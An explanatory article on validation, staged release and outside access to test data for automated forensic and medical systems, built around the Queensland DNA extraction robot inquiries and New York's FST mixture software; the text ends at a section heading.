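# Staged release and access to validation data for automated systems in forensics, medicine and criminal justice

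## What validation, staged release and evaluation access mean

Validation is testing that shows whether a method or system is fit for a stated use and what its error rates and limits are. Laboratories, hospitals and police forces rely on it when they hand part of their work to an automated system, such as a robot that extracts DNA or a program that scores a patient's risk of sepsis. Staged release means putting such a system into use in steps, each with a wider scope or less human review than the last. Evaluation access is what an outside tester, a regulator or a defendant may see or run to check the system.

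Suppose a forensic scientist reports to a criminal court that a swab held too little DNA for a profile. Her laboratory extracts DNA with a machine and stops work on any sample that measures below 10 units, and this swab measured 8. She does not know that the machine recovers only half as much DNA as the older manual method, which would have given 16 units and probably a profile. Everyone followed the procedure, but the court still received a false statement, because the low measurement came from the machine's poor recovery rather than a lack of DNA on the swab. Real losses can be much larger. AAP's *Backlog after 'flawed' DNA testing could take years* reports that an automated method in Queensland recovered up to 92 per cent less DNA than the manual technique.

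### Testing by the developer and testing by the user

Developmental validation is the testing that the maker of such a machine does before any particular laboratory adopts it. In a standard for DNA laboratories hosted by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the term covers gathering test data on a new method and determining its conditions and limitations. Local validation is the adopting organisation's own testing, on its own samples, equipment, staff and population. Forensic laboratories call this internal validation and use the results to check performance and write their operating procedures.

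A laboratory needs a local validation study even when the developmental study is good, because the maker has not tested under that laboratory's conditions. The maker may have used fresh blood on clean cotton, while the laboratory receives old saliva on dyed denim. Its staff may also prepare samples differently. Software can likewise perform differently with a new population or record system. A researcher quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warned that an AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

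The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a US body, treats a laboratory's own testing as a supplement to the developer's. SWGDAM's draft *Validation Guidelines for DNA Analysis Methods* (2026) lists what a laboratory must study where applicable, including known samples, real or mock evidence, precision and accuracy, mixtures, and contamination. The list also includes "sensitivity and stochastic" studies, which test how little DNA the method can handle and what chance effects appear when only a few copies are present. A study of very small amounts, run beside the manual method, would have exposed the loss in the scientist's laboratory. OSAC, the US committee system for forensic standards, has drafted a separate recommendation that covers only extraction methods.

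### One change at a time, and what ISO/IEC 17025 asks

Laboratories often want to change several things at once, since a new machine tends to come with new chemicals and software. The usual rule is to test each change separately. Suppose a robot halves the yield and a new chemical kit raises it by 80 per cent. Together they give 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 of the old yield, and a laboratory might well accept a drop of a tenth. Testing only the combination would hide the robot's fault, which would reappear in full when the laboratory changed the kit. Two changes that are harmless separately can still interfere with each other, so the laboratory should finish by testing the combination it means to use.

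The main international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it. The 2017 edition remains the reference point. A 2026 bulletin from UKAS, the British accreditation body, *Modules in a forensic science process*, announced a new name for the forensic guidance that assessors use with the standard, but no substantive change to the guidance. In Australia, NATA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) describes accreditation to the newer ISO 21043 forensic series as an extension of accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025.

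ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) distinguishes verification from validation, two words that people often use interchangeably. Verification means objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. Validation is verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". A machine that meets its maker's specification has therefore passed verification, but the specification may not cover the intended use, such as testing faint stains on denim. In the standard's example, a laboratory needs to validate a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water before using it on human serum.

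PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017), an assessor's checklist, restates the standard's clauses as questions. Before introducing any method, a laboratory must verify that it can achieve the required performance. It must also validate methods it has developed itself, non-standard methods, and standard methods it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. Moving a manual method onto a robot looks like a modification. When a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine the influence of the change, which is hard if it makes two changes at once, and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation.

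The personnel clauses matter as much for the scientist in the example. The laboratory must keep training records and authorise staff for specific kinds of work, including reporting and reviewing results, and its staff must be competent to judge the significance of deviations. It must also keep the validation procedure, the results and a statement of fitness for use, but the validation clause has no rule about who reads those results. A different clause requires the laboratory to make supporting documents readily available to staff, but its examples are instructions, standards, manuals and reference data. A laboratory could therefore plausibly satisfy an assessor even if the people who sign its reports have never opened the validation file.

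### The stages of a release

Most staged releases begin with past cases. The organisation runs the system on old records or samples whose answers it already knows. This is inexpensive, harms nobody and can be repeated at many settings. But somebody chose and tidied those cases. A patient's old record may also contain entries that staff added hours after the system would have had to give its answer, and a system tested with those entries will look better than it is.

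A silent trial removes that advantage. The system runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people who make the decisions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, describe it as integrating an AI system into the intended operational systems without affecting patient care. They say a hospital can use it to learn about local performance, suitable thresholds, fit with the workflow, and fairness between local groups. The trial also reveals missing or late data and the number of alerts per shift. Tikhomirov, Semmler, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found no formal guidelines for running one in health settings. Forensic laboratories also face a physical obstacle, because extraction uses up the sample. They can split large samples between the old and new methods,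 but for the faintest ones, where the answer matters most, they may have to rely on mock evidence.

A silent trial gives no information about what people do with a system's outputs, because nobody sees them. The organisation can start to study this in limited use, when the system runs at one site or on one type of case and a person reviews every output. It can then measure how often reviewers disagree with the system, how long a review takes and which errors reviewers catch. These measurements are more informative if reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the system's.

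The next stage is wider use with sampled review, and its main benefit is the larger number of cases. If a system makes no errors in 300 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Wider use also reveals differences between sites and whether staff stay careful once nobody checks all their work. The sample has to include negative results, because a laboratory that reviews only the profiles its machine produced will never find the swabs the machine wrongly abandoned.

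In routine use, the organisation monitors the system for as long as it runs, because a trial of fixed length cannot cover later changes in populations, worn parts and supplier updates. ISO/IEC 17025 also has a clause on monitoring. The methods in PJLA's checklist include control materials, blind samples and comparisons with other laboratories. The laboratory must record the data so that trends are detectable, and must act to prevent incorrect reports when results fall outside limits it set beforehand.

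A gate is the condition that the organisation must meet before moving from one stage to the next. For the DNA machine, a usable gate might be at least 95 per cent of the manual yield on 100 split samples, 30 of them near the cut-off. The organisation has to write the condition down before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure the system passes. It also has to name someone with the authority to refuse the move to the next stage. *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice (‘the Code’) Validation Gap Analysis* (Kotecha, 2023) records a similar rule from the first version of the English forensic code, which required methods to meet acceptance criteria derived from the needs of their end users. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* (2025) has been in force since 2 October 2025.

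### Measures of accuracy

A single figure for "accuracy" is rarely enough to decide whether a system passes a gate. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, which is what a doctor or investigator looking at an alert wants to know. All three depend on the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, an alert or a risk category.

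The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 people. At the lower threshold the system has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. At the higher threshold the figures are 70 per cent and 1 per cent.

| People with the condition | Threshold | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Lower | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 82% |
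| 100 | Lower | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | Higher | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

The first two rows describe the same system at the same threshold. About four alerts in five are correct in a group where one person in five has the condition, but more than four in five are false where one person in a hundred has it, because there are many more healthy people to flag by mistake. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and p the share of people with the condition, the positive predictive value is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), which falls as p falls even if s and f do not change. A developer can therefore honestly report results from a group with many positive cases and still mislead a hospital or police force that searches a general population.

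Raising the threshold cuts false alarms by four-fifths and triples missed cases. Test results cannot determine whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how much harm a missed case and a false alarm each cause.

### Why a pass is too little for the people who sign

Sign-off staff are the people who approve, report or act on a system's output and are accountable for it. If they know only that the system passed, they know it was good enough on average for some purpose, but not whether the case in front of them falls within the tested range. The scientist with the swab needed to know the machine's yield compared with the manual method and its performance near the cut-off. She could then have asked for a manual extraction from whatever was left of the sample, or at least worded her report more carefully.

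Courts have reason to want the same facts. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics* cites the English practice direction on expert evidence, which lets a court weighing an expert's opinion consider the extent and quality of the data behind it and the validity of the methods that produced the data. An expert who has seen only a certificate can say little about the data or the methods.

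Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes the gap worse. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or to do nothing because no alert came. The scientist's position is closer to the second. A visible stain on the swab might have made her wonder about a reading of 8, but the machine had given a number. Error rates and training probably don't remove the bias, but they give a reviewer specific grounds for doubt. They are most useful before the first live case, when reviewers haven't yet formed habits of trust.

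### Levels of evaluation access

People outside the organisation may see much less than its own staff. At the lowest level of access, they receive a summary of the tests and the developer's conclusions. With the full results, they can recalculate the error rates, look for weak spots in particular groups or sample types, and notice tests that nobody ran. A document from Cybergenetics (2023), which makes the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, lists the validation studies in a summary and describes the studies themselves as "available upon request".

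An outsider who can run the system can choose their own tests, including difficult cases. Access to the source code, or to the internals of an AI model, lets them look for faults that only rare inputs would trigger and find out why an error happened. This access doesn't replace the other levels, since a person can read every line of a program and still not know how often it is wrong on real samples.

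According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology held that groups with no part in developing a method should test it, as well as its developers. Developers can fairly reply that code can be a trade secret, that test records can contain patients' data or victims' DNA, and that open access to a system may help someone who wants to defeat it. These are mostly reasons to put conditions on access, such as a confidentiality agreement or a secure room, and are weaker reasons for giving a defendant only a summary.

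### The cost of waiting

All this testing takes time, and delay does harm too. A hospital running a silent trial of a system that works is withholding alerts that might have saved patients. While a laboratory validates a faster machine, samples pile up, suspects wait in custody and some offenders remain free. Existing methods also produce errors, often unmeasured, so a new system should be compared with current practice. Requiring it to be nearly perfect would keep some worse methods in use.

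Skipped tests can cause delay as well. The Queensland laboratory was already reviewing 37,000 cases when a second inquiry raised the prospect of retesting more than 100,000 samples, and AAP reported that the backlog could take three years to clear. Testing can also cause delay without finding a fault, but laboratories that spend a year testing a sound machine do not make the news. Staged release is a compromise between the delay caused by testing and the problems caused by skipping it. The organisation gets some benefit early by using the system first where an error would do least damage or be easiest to reverse, and it keeps its longest tests for the other cases.

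Four questions apply to any system of this kind:

1. In what order did the organisation test the system and put it into use, and what condition did it have to meet before each step?
2. Did the test results, including the error rates and limits, reach the people who sign off the outputs?
3. When did those people receive their training, before the first live case or after it?
4. Who outside the organisation could check the tests, and at what level of access?

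## The DNA extraction robot in Queensland, 2007 to 2016

Queensland Health's forensic laboratory began extracting DNA from crime-scene samples with a robot on 29 October 2007 and used the method, with one interruption, until November 2016. Before the launch, the laboratory's own scientists had compared the robot with the manual method, in tests the laboratory called Project 13, and had measured a large loss of DNA. Those results drew public attention only in 2023, when the state government appointed Annabelle Bennett, a retired Federal Court judge with a science degree, to lead the Commission of Inquiry to examine DNA Project 13 Concerns. Her final report of November 2023 is the main official account of the case.

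### A backlog and money for robots

In the mid-2000s the laboratory was under considerable pressure to reduce a large backlog of samples. *Introduction of a Failed DNA Extraction Method at Queensland Health*, Kirsty Wright's statement to Bennett, suggests that the laboratory may have adopted the robot to get faster results and so meet a pledge from the 2004 state election. Wright, a forensic scientist who had once worked in the laboratory's major crime team, became the method's leading critic.

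A ministerial taskforce reported on the laboratory in October 2005. Counsel assisting the Commission of Inquiry to examine DNA Project 13 Concerns (2023) said the taskforce had reported that money was being put aside for a robotic system and that validating one might take up to 12 months. The taskforce also gave advice on third-party validation, or testing by a body outside the laboratory.

The laboratory bought two MultiPROBE II robots in 2006 but did not report on its choice of chemistry for them until June 2007, about four months before the launch. The taskforce's upper limit was twelve months, so four months was not necessarily too short, but the team had little time to spare if a test went badly. Laboratory staff carried out the tests themselves.

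### How extraction works

Extraction gets DNA out of a stain and into a small volume of clean liquid. The first step is lysis, in which chemicals break open the cells on a piece of swab or cloth. The laboratory's new kit, DNA IQ from the American company Promega, contains magnetic particles that DNA sticks to. A magnet holds the particles in place while a wash carries away dirt, dye and proteins. In the last step, elution, a different liquid loosens the DNA from the particles so it can be drawn off. The laboratory then measures the DNA's concentration, copies selected parts of it many times (amplification) and reads the profile.

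DNA can be lost at each step. Weak lysis leaves cells in the fabric, careless washing removes some of the particles, and incomplete elution leaves DNA stuck to them. Later steps cannot recover it. Amplification copies only the DNA that reaches it, and when very few copies do, parts of the profile may be missing.

### Project 9 and Project 11: the kit and the manual method

In Project 9, seven scientists compared Promega's DNA IQ kit with four other extraction kits and recommended DNA IQ for manual use. It was to replace an older chemistry called Chelex. Thomas Nurthen, the senior scientist on the automation project, told the inquiry that Chelex often left impurities that made it hard to obtain a profile, and that DNA IQ gave cleaner DNA. Counsel assisting said nobody was suggesting that the kit was unfit for its purpose.

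Automation still had some influence on the choice. Nurthen recalled that the laboratory could have validated any of the kits on the robots, but that only DNA IQ had a ready-made protocol for that machine. It came from the Centre of Forensic Sciences in Toronto, which had validated it on the MultiPROBE, and PerkinElmer supplied the protocol with the robot. The Queensland scientists started from it and changed parts of it.

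Project 11, which ran from about June to October 2007, was a validation of the modified kit in manual use. In his evidence, Vojtech Hlinka, a member of the automation team, identified four changes to Promega's method. One added an extra lysis step with proteinase K, an enzyme that digests proteins, and another lowered the lysis temperature from about 65 to 37 degrees Celsius. Both came from Toronto. The lower temperature allowed the laboratory to treat many materials the same way, including chewing gum, which went sticky at the higher temperature and clogged the pipettes. Hlinka said material that melted could also trap DNA and reduce the yield.

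Bennett asked whether anyone had checked how the lower temperature affected samples that did not need it. Nurthen replied that Toronto used 37 degrees for all its samples, and later added that the proteinase K somewhat made up for the cooler lysis. Those were sensible reasons to try the protocol, but the Queensland laboratory had changed it since Toronto validated it. According to Bennett's final report, the laboratory did not test the four changes separately. Even if the modified method worked well by hand, the team would not have known which change to investigate when yields later fell.

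### Project 13: the robot against the manual method

In Project 13 the laboratory moved the modified chemistry onto the robot and compared the results with manual extraction, using mock samples of blood and cells. The comparison was well chosen because the manual method used the same kit, so any difference in results would mostly reflect the robot and how it handled the liquids.

The team called this work a verification. But in evidence to the Commission of Inquiry to Examine DNA Project 13 Concerns, Nurthen said that a modified protocol needs the extra work of a validation. By that standard, Project 13 should have been a validation, and the ISO/IEC 17025 rule on modified methods would also require one.

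The comparison still exposed the fault. The automated method recovered no detectable DNA from blood diluted to 1/100 and 1/1,000 on cotton and rayon swabs. Dilution imitates a faint stain or a smear that somebody has tried to wash off, both of which forensic laboratories often receive. Wright describes the robot as a hundred times less sensitive than the manual method. She probably means that the robot needed blood a hundred times more concentrated to detect anything, for example if the manual method still worked at 1/1,000 but the robot worked only down to 1/10.

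The loss of up to 92 per cent that AAP reported appears in Wright's statement, and she attributes the figure to the Project 13 report. In her summary she writes "up to 92%", which describes the worst result, but she later omits "up to" and gives 92 per cent as the robot's general shortfall.

The typical loss seems to have been smaller. She also estimates from the Project 13 data that the robot recovered about half as much DNA as Chelex. If the robot typically recovered only 8 per cent of the manual DNA IQ yield, then Chelex recovered about 16 per cent of it, and the new kit used by hand must have yielded about six times as much DNA as Chelex. Nurthen praised the kit for cleaner DNA, and he would surely have mentioned a sixfold gain in quantity. The 92 per cent was therefore probably the loss in one group of samples. That loss was still very large, and the robot recovered no detectable DNA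 from the two weakest dilutions of blood on swabs.

### Ten drafts and an unclaimed abstract

According to the abstract of the Project 13 report, the automated and manual methods gave comparable results, but the report's own data contradicted this. The abstract may have been written with strong samples in mind, since a large bloodstain can lose most of its DNA and still give a full profile. But the laboratory also meant to use the robot on faint stains, and a manager who read only the abstract would not have learned that the robot had failed on them.

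It is not clear who wrote that sentence, and no witness who gave evidence to Bennett claimed to have written the abstract. Ten drafts of the report survive, none of them final. The latest dates from about August 2008, ten months after the launch. If anyone completed and signed a final version before the robot went live, it has not survived. The laboratory had test results but apparently no finished document that compared them with a standard and recorded a named person's decision to proceed.

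### A launch with the yield problem open

Staff raised concerns about the low yield on 9 October 2007, twenty days before the launch, and again on 16 October. The laboratory went ahead with what it called a "slow implementation", in which it would train staff as the robot came into use, and planned to optimise the method afterwards. The exhibits in the Commission of Inquiry to examine DNA Project 13 Concerns' *Hearings* include a standard operating procedure for the robot that took effect on 24 October, five days before the first live work.

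This plan partly resembled a staged release, since the laboratory did not intend to switch everything over at once, but it set no performance requirement to meet before launch. If it had required any minimum yield on diluted blood, the data the team already had would have stopped the launch. The plan also made the mistake of putting the riskiest work, running evidence through the robot, before the method was optimised. Extraction uses up the sample, so the robot was consuming evidence while the team waited to improve the method.

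In 2008 the laboratory found contamination in samples the robot had processed and withdrew the robot. Contamination is easier to notice than a poor yield. Each batch contains a negative control, a blank that should hold no DNA, so a profile from the blank is an obvious sign of error. A weak result caused by poor extraction looks the same as one from a swab that never held much DNA. The exhibits include several investigations of DNA in negative controls, which is consistent with this difference.

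In 2008, Projects 21 and 22 moved lysis, the first step, off the robot, so staff did it by hand and the machine did the rest. The robot returned to casework in 2009 after the laboratory had tested only part of the revised process. Wright reads the results of Projects 21 and 22 as evidence that the method was still losing DNA. Whether or not she is right, changing the first step was a good reason to repeat the whole comparison with manual extraction, including the faint samples that the robot had failed on in 2007.

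The laboratory had another warning in 2011, when it tested a newer robot, the Maxwell 16, as Project 70. The Maxwell recovered up to eight times as much DNA from trace amounts of blood as the old method had. Like the earlier figure, this was a maximum for faint samples. The laboratory began using the Maxwell but kept the MultiPROBE in use as well, and did not retire the older method for another five years.

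### What the reporting scientists knew

The reporting scientists, who interpret the profiles and write the statements that police and courts rely on, needed the Project 13 data most. Bennett's final report does not establish which of the test results they saw, if any, or when they received any training on the new method.

How the laboratory divided its work makes a gap plausible. The automation team that tested the robot was separate from the analytical team that ran extractions, though the two consulted each other, and reporting was a third job. The exhibits include training modules on automated extraction with the DNA IQ kit. The title suggests that these taught staff how to carry out the procedure, rather than teaching reporting scientists what a low reading from this particular robot might mean.

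At least one reporting scientist, however, had known the test data. Nurthen, whom Wright names as the lead author of the Project 13 report, took up that role in 2012, four years before the method went out of use. He could have told others, but that is a poor substitute for showing the results to everyone who signed a statement.

### The first inquiry and the 2018 threshold

In 2022, Walter Sofronoff, a former judge, led the first inquiry into the laboratory, which mainly examined a later fault. Early in 2018, after its managers had presented an "Options Paper" to the police, the laboratory stopped profiling many samples that measured below 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microlitre. It reported them as containing insufficient DNA, and continued to do so until 2022. Sofronoff found these statements untrue, because further work on some of the samples would have produced a profile.

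The two faults did not overlap in time, because the laboratory retired the MultiPROBE method more than a year before it introduced the threshold, but they could lead to the same false statement. The robot lost the DNA, so the reading came out too low, whereas with the threshold the laboratory could draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct reading. Wright considers the extraction failure more serious, although the threshold was the fault Sofronoff examined at length.

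### How the first inquiry missed the data

Sofronoff's inquiry had the Project 13 report. Linzi Wilson-Wilde, one of the inquiry's experts, attached it to her own report but did not discuss the loss of yield. Nurthen and Allan McNevin each gave the inquiry a statement about problems with the robot. McNevin had managed the extraction section and was the senior author of Project 70. According to Wright, neither mentioned the low yield. Wright and two other experts, Bruce Budowle and Johanna Veth, were meanwhile reviewing the laboratory's work on the 2013 killing of Shandee Blackburn. Nobody gave them the Project 13 report, and they did not know it existed.

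They came across the fault through the laboratory's positive controls instead. A positive control is a sample with a known, large amount of DNA that laboratories extract with each batch to check that the process works. This laboratory used 30 microlitres of blood dried on a swab. The three experts first looked at the finished profiles from the controls in the Blackburn batches. The profiles were strong and complete, so all three experts passed the controls.

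Wright was still puzzled that some Blackburn samples had given no profile, and on 11 November 2022 she asked for the concentrations the laboratory had measured before amplification. She received figures for 1,713 blood controls from 2012 and 2013. Because the laboratory made every control in the same way, she expected little variation, but the highest reading was 7,945 times the lowest. Controls from three of the batches with important Blackburn evidence were between 3.2 and 5.1 times lower than the average.

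Veth then sorted the Blackburn controls by extraction method and found that those from the MultiPROBE were much the weaker. A larger comparison confirmed the pattern:

| Extraction robot, 2012–2013 | Blood controls | Average concentration (nanograms per microlitre) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | 700 | 2.065 |
| MultiPROBE II | 654 | 0.548 |

On these figures, the older robot delivered about 73 per cent less DNA than the newer one, the Maxwell. They can't be used to check the 92 per cent figure, which came from a comparison with manual extraction. Project 13 had found a large loss in a small trial, and these figures show one in ordinary use, across hundreds of batches over a year. Budowle and Veth called the difference compelling in their report to Sofronoff, but warned that it might have other causes and that they had run out of time to investigate it. One possible cause is a difference in the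 volume of the final liquid, because the same amount of DNA in twice the liquid has half the concentration.

The laboratory had held these numbers since 2012 and 2013. According to Wright, it did not notice the problem because staff looked at the finished profile of each control and not at its DNA concentration. When a control came out weak, the laboratory automatically put more of the extract into amplification. To supply one nanogram of DNA, it needed about half a microlitre of an average Maxwell control or 1.8 microlitres of an average MultiPROBE one. Enough extract was available for either, so the two profiles would look alike. Checking the profiles could therefore reveal a complete breakdown of extraction but not a serious loss of DNA. With a faint crime-scene sample, the laboratory cannot make up for such a loss by adding more extract, so a fourfold loss can mean no profile at all.

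The experts confirmed the pattern two days before they gave evidence on 25 November 2022. They assumed the method had worked at first and failed later. Wright writes that none of them considered that it might have been failing during its original tests, because launching it in that state would have been reckless. Sofronoff concluded that the laboratory's methods made it impossible to say whether there had been DNA in the relevant places in the Blackburn case. In Recommendation 105, he told the laboratory to review the robot's old controls, find out how long it had performed badly and decide whether retesting would be useful.

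Wright kept reading after that inquiry closed. In 2023 she found the Project 13 report on the inquiry's public website and saw that the loss began before the launch. She had no official role by then, but she had access to the full results. In their 2022 review, the experts had needed a year of control data and some luck to reach a less complete answer. They would have reached it much sooner if someone had sent them the report.

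### Systemic failure or knowing misconduct

Bennett found a systemic failure at the laboratory and no evidence of deliberate misconduct. According to the Queensland Government (2023), she considered Project 13 "fatally flawed" but found nothing to undermine public confidence in the laboratory's current work. Her remit was narrow. It concerned the automated method used from October 2007 to November 2016, as counsel assisting stressed in his closing address to the Commission of Inquiry to examine DNA Project 13 Concerns.

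Wright is more critical, arguing that the Project 13 report shows the laboratory knew the method would fail before introducing it, and that Project 70 shows it still knew in 2011. She believes the method wasted evidence on a large scale, led to wrong outcomes in court and left violent offenders unidentified. She also faults Nurthen and McNevin for not disclosing the low yields to Sofronoff.

The scientists defended their work as a reasonable path to automation. They had started from a protocol that another forensic laboratory had validated on the same robot. Nurthen said the team also tested the system with inhibitors (substances that interfere with copying DNA) and with different materials, tests that a simple verification might not have included. They had meant to optimise the method once it was running.

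The concerns of 9 and 16 October support Wright on the important point that people in the laboratory knew about the yield before the launch. They don't show that anyone meant to lose evidence or deceive a court. The plan to improve the method afterwards suggests that staff saw a weakness they expected to fix, and the contamination of 2008 could plausibly have diverted their attention. Bennett's finding seems the better supported of the two, but it isn't very reassuring, because nobody had to act in bad faith for the laboratory to use the method for most of nine years. The same thing could happen in any laboratory where no one person is required to compare the results with a standard and reject a method that doesn't meet it.

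### Retesting

Bennett's final report puts the number of casework samples exposed to the fault at 103,187. This is not a count of wrong results, since samples with plenty of DNA would mostly have given a usable profile anyway. The harm lies among the weak and negative results, and the total does not show how many of those would have come out differently with manual extraction.

After the first inquiry, the government renamed the laboratory Forensic Science Queensland and put Wilson-Wilde in charge. Before Bennett's hearings, the laboratory had decided to extend its retesting back to October 2007, capacity permitting. The Canberra Times' *Inquiry finds DNA testing method fundamentally flawed* reports that Bennett recommended reviewing every case that used the method from 2007 to 2016 and including those cases in the historical review that followed the Sofronoff inquiry. The government accepted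 both recommendations on 20 November 2023. Six weeks earlier, a police review going back to 2007 had added the last 7,000 of the historical review's 37,000 cases.

Retesting cannot recover everything the robot lost. If a second swab or an untouched piece of fabric survives, the laboratory can extract DNA from it with a better method. If only the old extract is left, the laboratory can concentrate it and try for a profile, but any DNA that never reached the extract is gone. The law also limits how long samples can be stored. InQueensland's *It could take years* (2023) reported that the government was considering extending that limit while the laboratory worked through the backlog. The government thought the work might take three years, which would be until about November 2026.

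## DNA mixture software and access to its validation data

After recovering enough DNA from a sample, a laboratory still has to interpret it, and many samples contain DNA from several people. Since about 2010, laboratories have used software to assess whether a particular person's DNA is in such a mixture, a technique called probabilistic genotyping. A fault in the software can be as hard to notice as the lost DNA in Queensland, because the program still returns a plausible number and nobody knows the correct answer in casework.

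### Mixtures and likelihood ratios

A DNA profile records variants, called alleles, at a set of places in the genome called loci. Each person has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent, and the two may be the same. More than two alleles at several loci indicate a mixture of DNA from different people. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for NIST, compares separating the contributors' profiles to separating fingerprints left on top of one another. Contributors often share alleles, so counting alleles doesn't establish how many people contributed. In very small samples, some alleles fail to appear, which analysts call drop-out, and contamination or copying errors can add false ones.

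Laboratories usually agree on a good DNA sample from one person, but in studies spanning two decades they have reached a wide range of results from the same mixture. Software removes some of that variation by applying the same calculation every time, though the analyst still makes choices, such as how many contributors to assume.

The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person contributed instead. Suppose a knife handle carries DNA from its owner and one other person. At one locus the owner has alleles 12 and 14, the mixture shows 12, 14 and 16, and the suspect has 14 and 16. If the suspect is the other person, the mixture should show exactly these alleles, so the probability of the results is 1. An unknown person would produce the same results only with at least one 16 and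 no alleles other than 12, 14 and 16. If these alleles have population frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the share of people with such a genotype is 2(0.1 × 0.1) + 2(0.2 × 0.1) + 0.1² = 0.07. The ratio is 1/0.07, or about 14. Ratios from independent loci multiply, so ten loci like this one would give a ratio of about 350 billion.

A ratio of 14 means that the results are 14 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he didn't. It doesn't mean he is 14 times as likely as not to have contributed. If 1,000 other men were otherwise just as likely to have held the knife, the odds that he held it are only about 14 to 1,000.

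Now suppose the suspect has alleles 16 and 18, but no 18 appears. A simple matching rule would exclude him, but software allows for the chance that his 18 dropped out. If each of the second person's alleles has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out, the likelihood ratio at this locus is about 0.14, which favours him. If the chance is 30 per cent, the ratio is about 2.8, which counts against him, even though only an assumption in the model has changed. For this reason, Butler and colleagues say that analysts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true ratio.

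Some programs use only the list of alleles and assumed rates of drop-out. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) was one of these. Continuous programs, such as the better-known STRmix and TrueAllele, also use the strength of each allele's signal, which helps to show who contributed more DNA.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The Office of Chief Medical Examiner in New York built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for its own laboratory. Adele Mitchell developed the program and a team of the laboratory's analysts validated it, according to *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (2016). The state's forensic science commission approved it in 2010. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) points out that the validation covered only mixtures of two or three people.

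The laboratory later changed the code. The new version added up the population frequencies of all the alleles it found at a locus and, if the total exceeded 0.97, left that locus out of the calculation without notifying the analyst. Neither the publications about FST nor the validation materials mentioned the rule, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey's appeal judges in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision about access to TrueAllele's code.

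Leaving out a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. If its ratio would have been 5, the omission helps the defendant, but if it would have been 0.1, the final figure is ten times too high. Where the alleles in the mixture make up 97 per cent of those in the population, about 94 per cent of people (0.97 × 0.97) have both of their alleles in the mixture, so the locus often provides little evidence about whether they contributed to it. For the other 6 per cent, the locus may have been evidence that they did not. The New Jersey judges wrote that FST overestimated the likelihood of guilt, which could well be true for some defendants, but the rule could also work in a defendant's favour.

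For years, the laboratory had resisted defence lawyers' requests to see the code. In 2016 a federal judge refused to block a subpoena for it, and Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, examined it under a protective order. This was the first outside review of FST's code, according to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. Adams found the rule about dropping loci, as well as coding errors, and concluded that the program did not carry out the method the laboratory had validated. By then the laboratory had used FST in over a thousand cases. The code became public in 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica asked Judge Valerie Caproni to lift the protective order, according to SOFREP's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*.

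The laboratory defended FST as a valid method and presented its replacement, STRmix, as an upgrade. The Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, noted that the office announced the end of FST only after handing over the code. The review may have hastened the decision, but STRmix uses more of the data, which was reason enough to switch. In 2020, New York's highest court held that lower courts had been wrong to treat repeated rulings in favour of FST as proof of its reliability.

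### When a change calls for new validation

The ISO/IEC 17025 rule on modified methods depends on whether a change affects the original validation, which a programmer can't reliably judge by looking at the change. In *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*, Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) call FST's modifications, which included a rule for skipping uninformative loci, "seemingly minor".

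A better check is to run the old and new versions on the original validation samples and compare every ratio. If none has changed, the old results still apply; otherwise, the laboratory needs to repeat the study for the affected type of sample and tell its analysts. The comparison must include samples that the change can affect. Two people have at most four alleles between them at a locus, so two-person mixtures would rarely reach FST's limit and could make the change look harmless. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020) reports building a near clone of FST and testing the rule on three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a locus.

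Validation results therefore describe the version of a program that was tested. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the New Jersey judges that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. The newer version may not have been worse, but somebody has to show that the older studies still apply to it.

The change also misled the people who signed the reports. An FST analyst could have read the entire validation study and still been wrong about how the program treated some loci, whereas Queensland's reporting scientists may never have seen the robot's test results.

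### Who has tested STRmix and TrueAllele

Government forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix. TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh. Mark Perlin co-founded the company, designed the program and often testifies about it.

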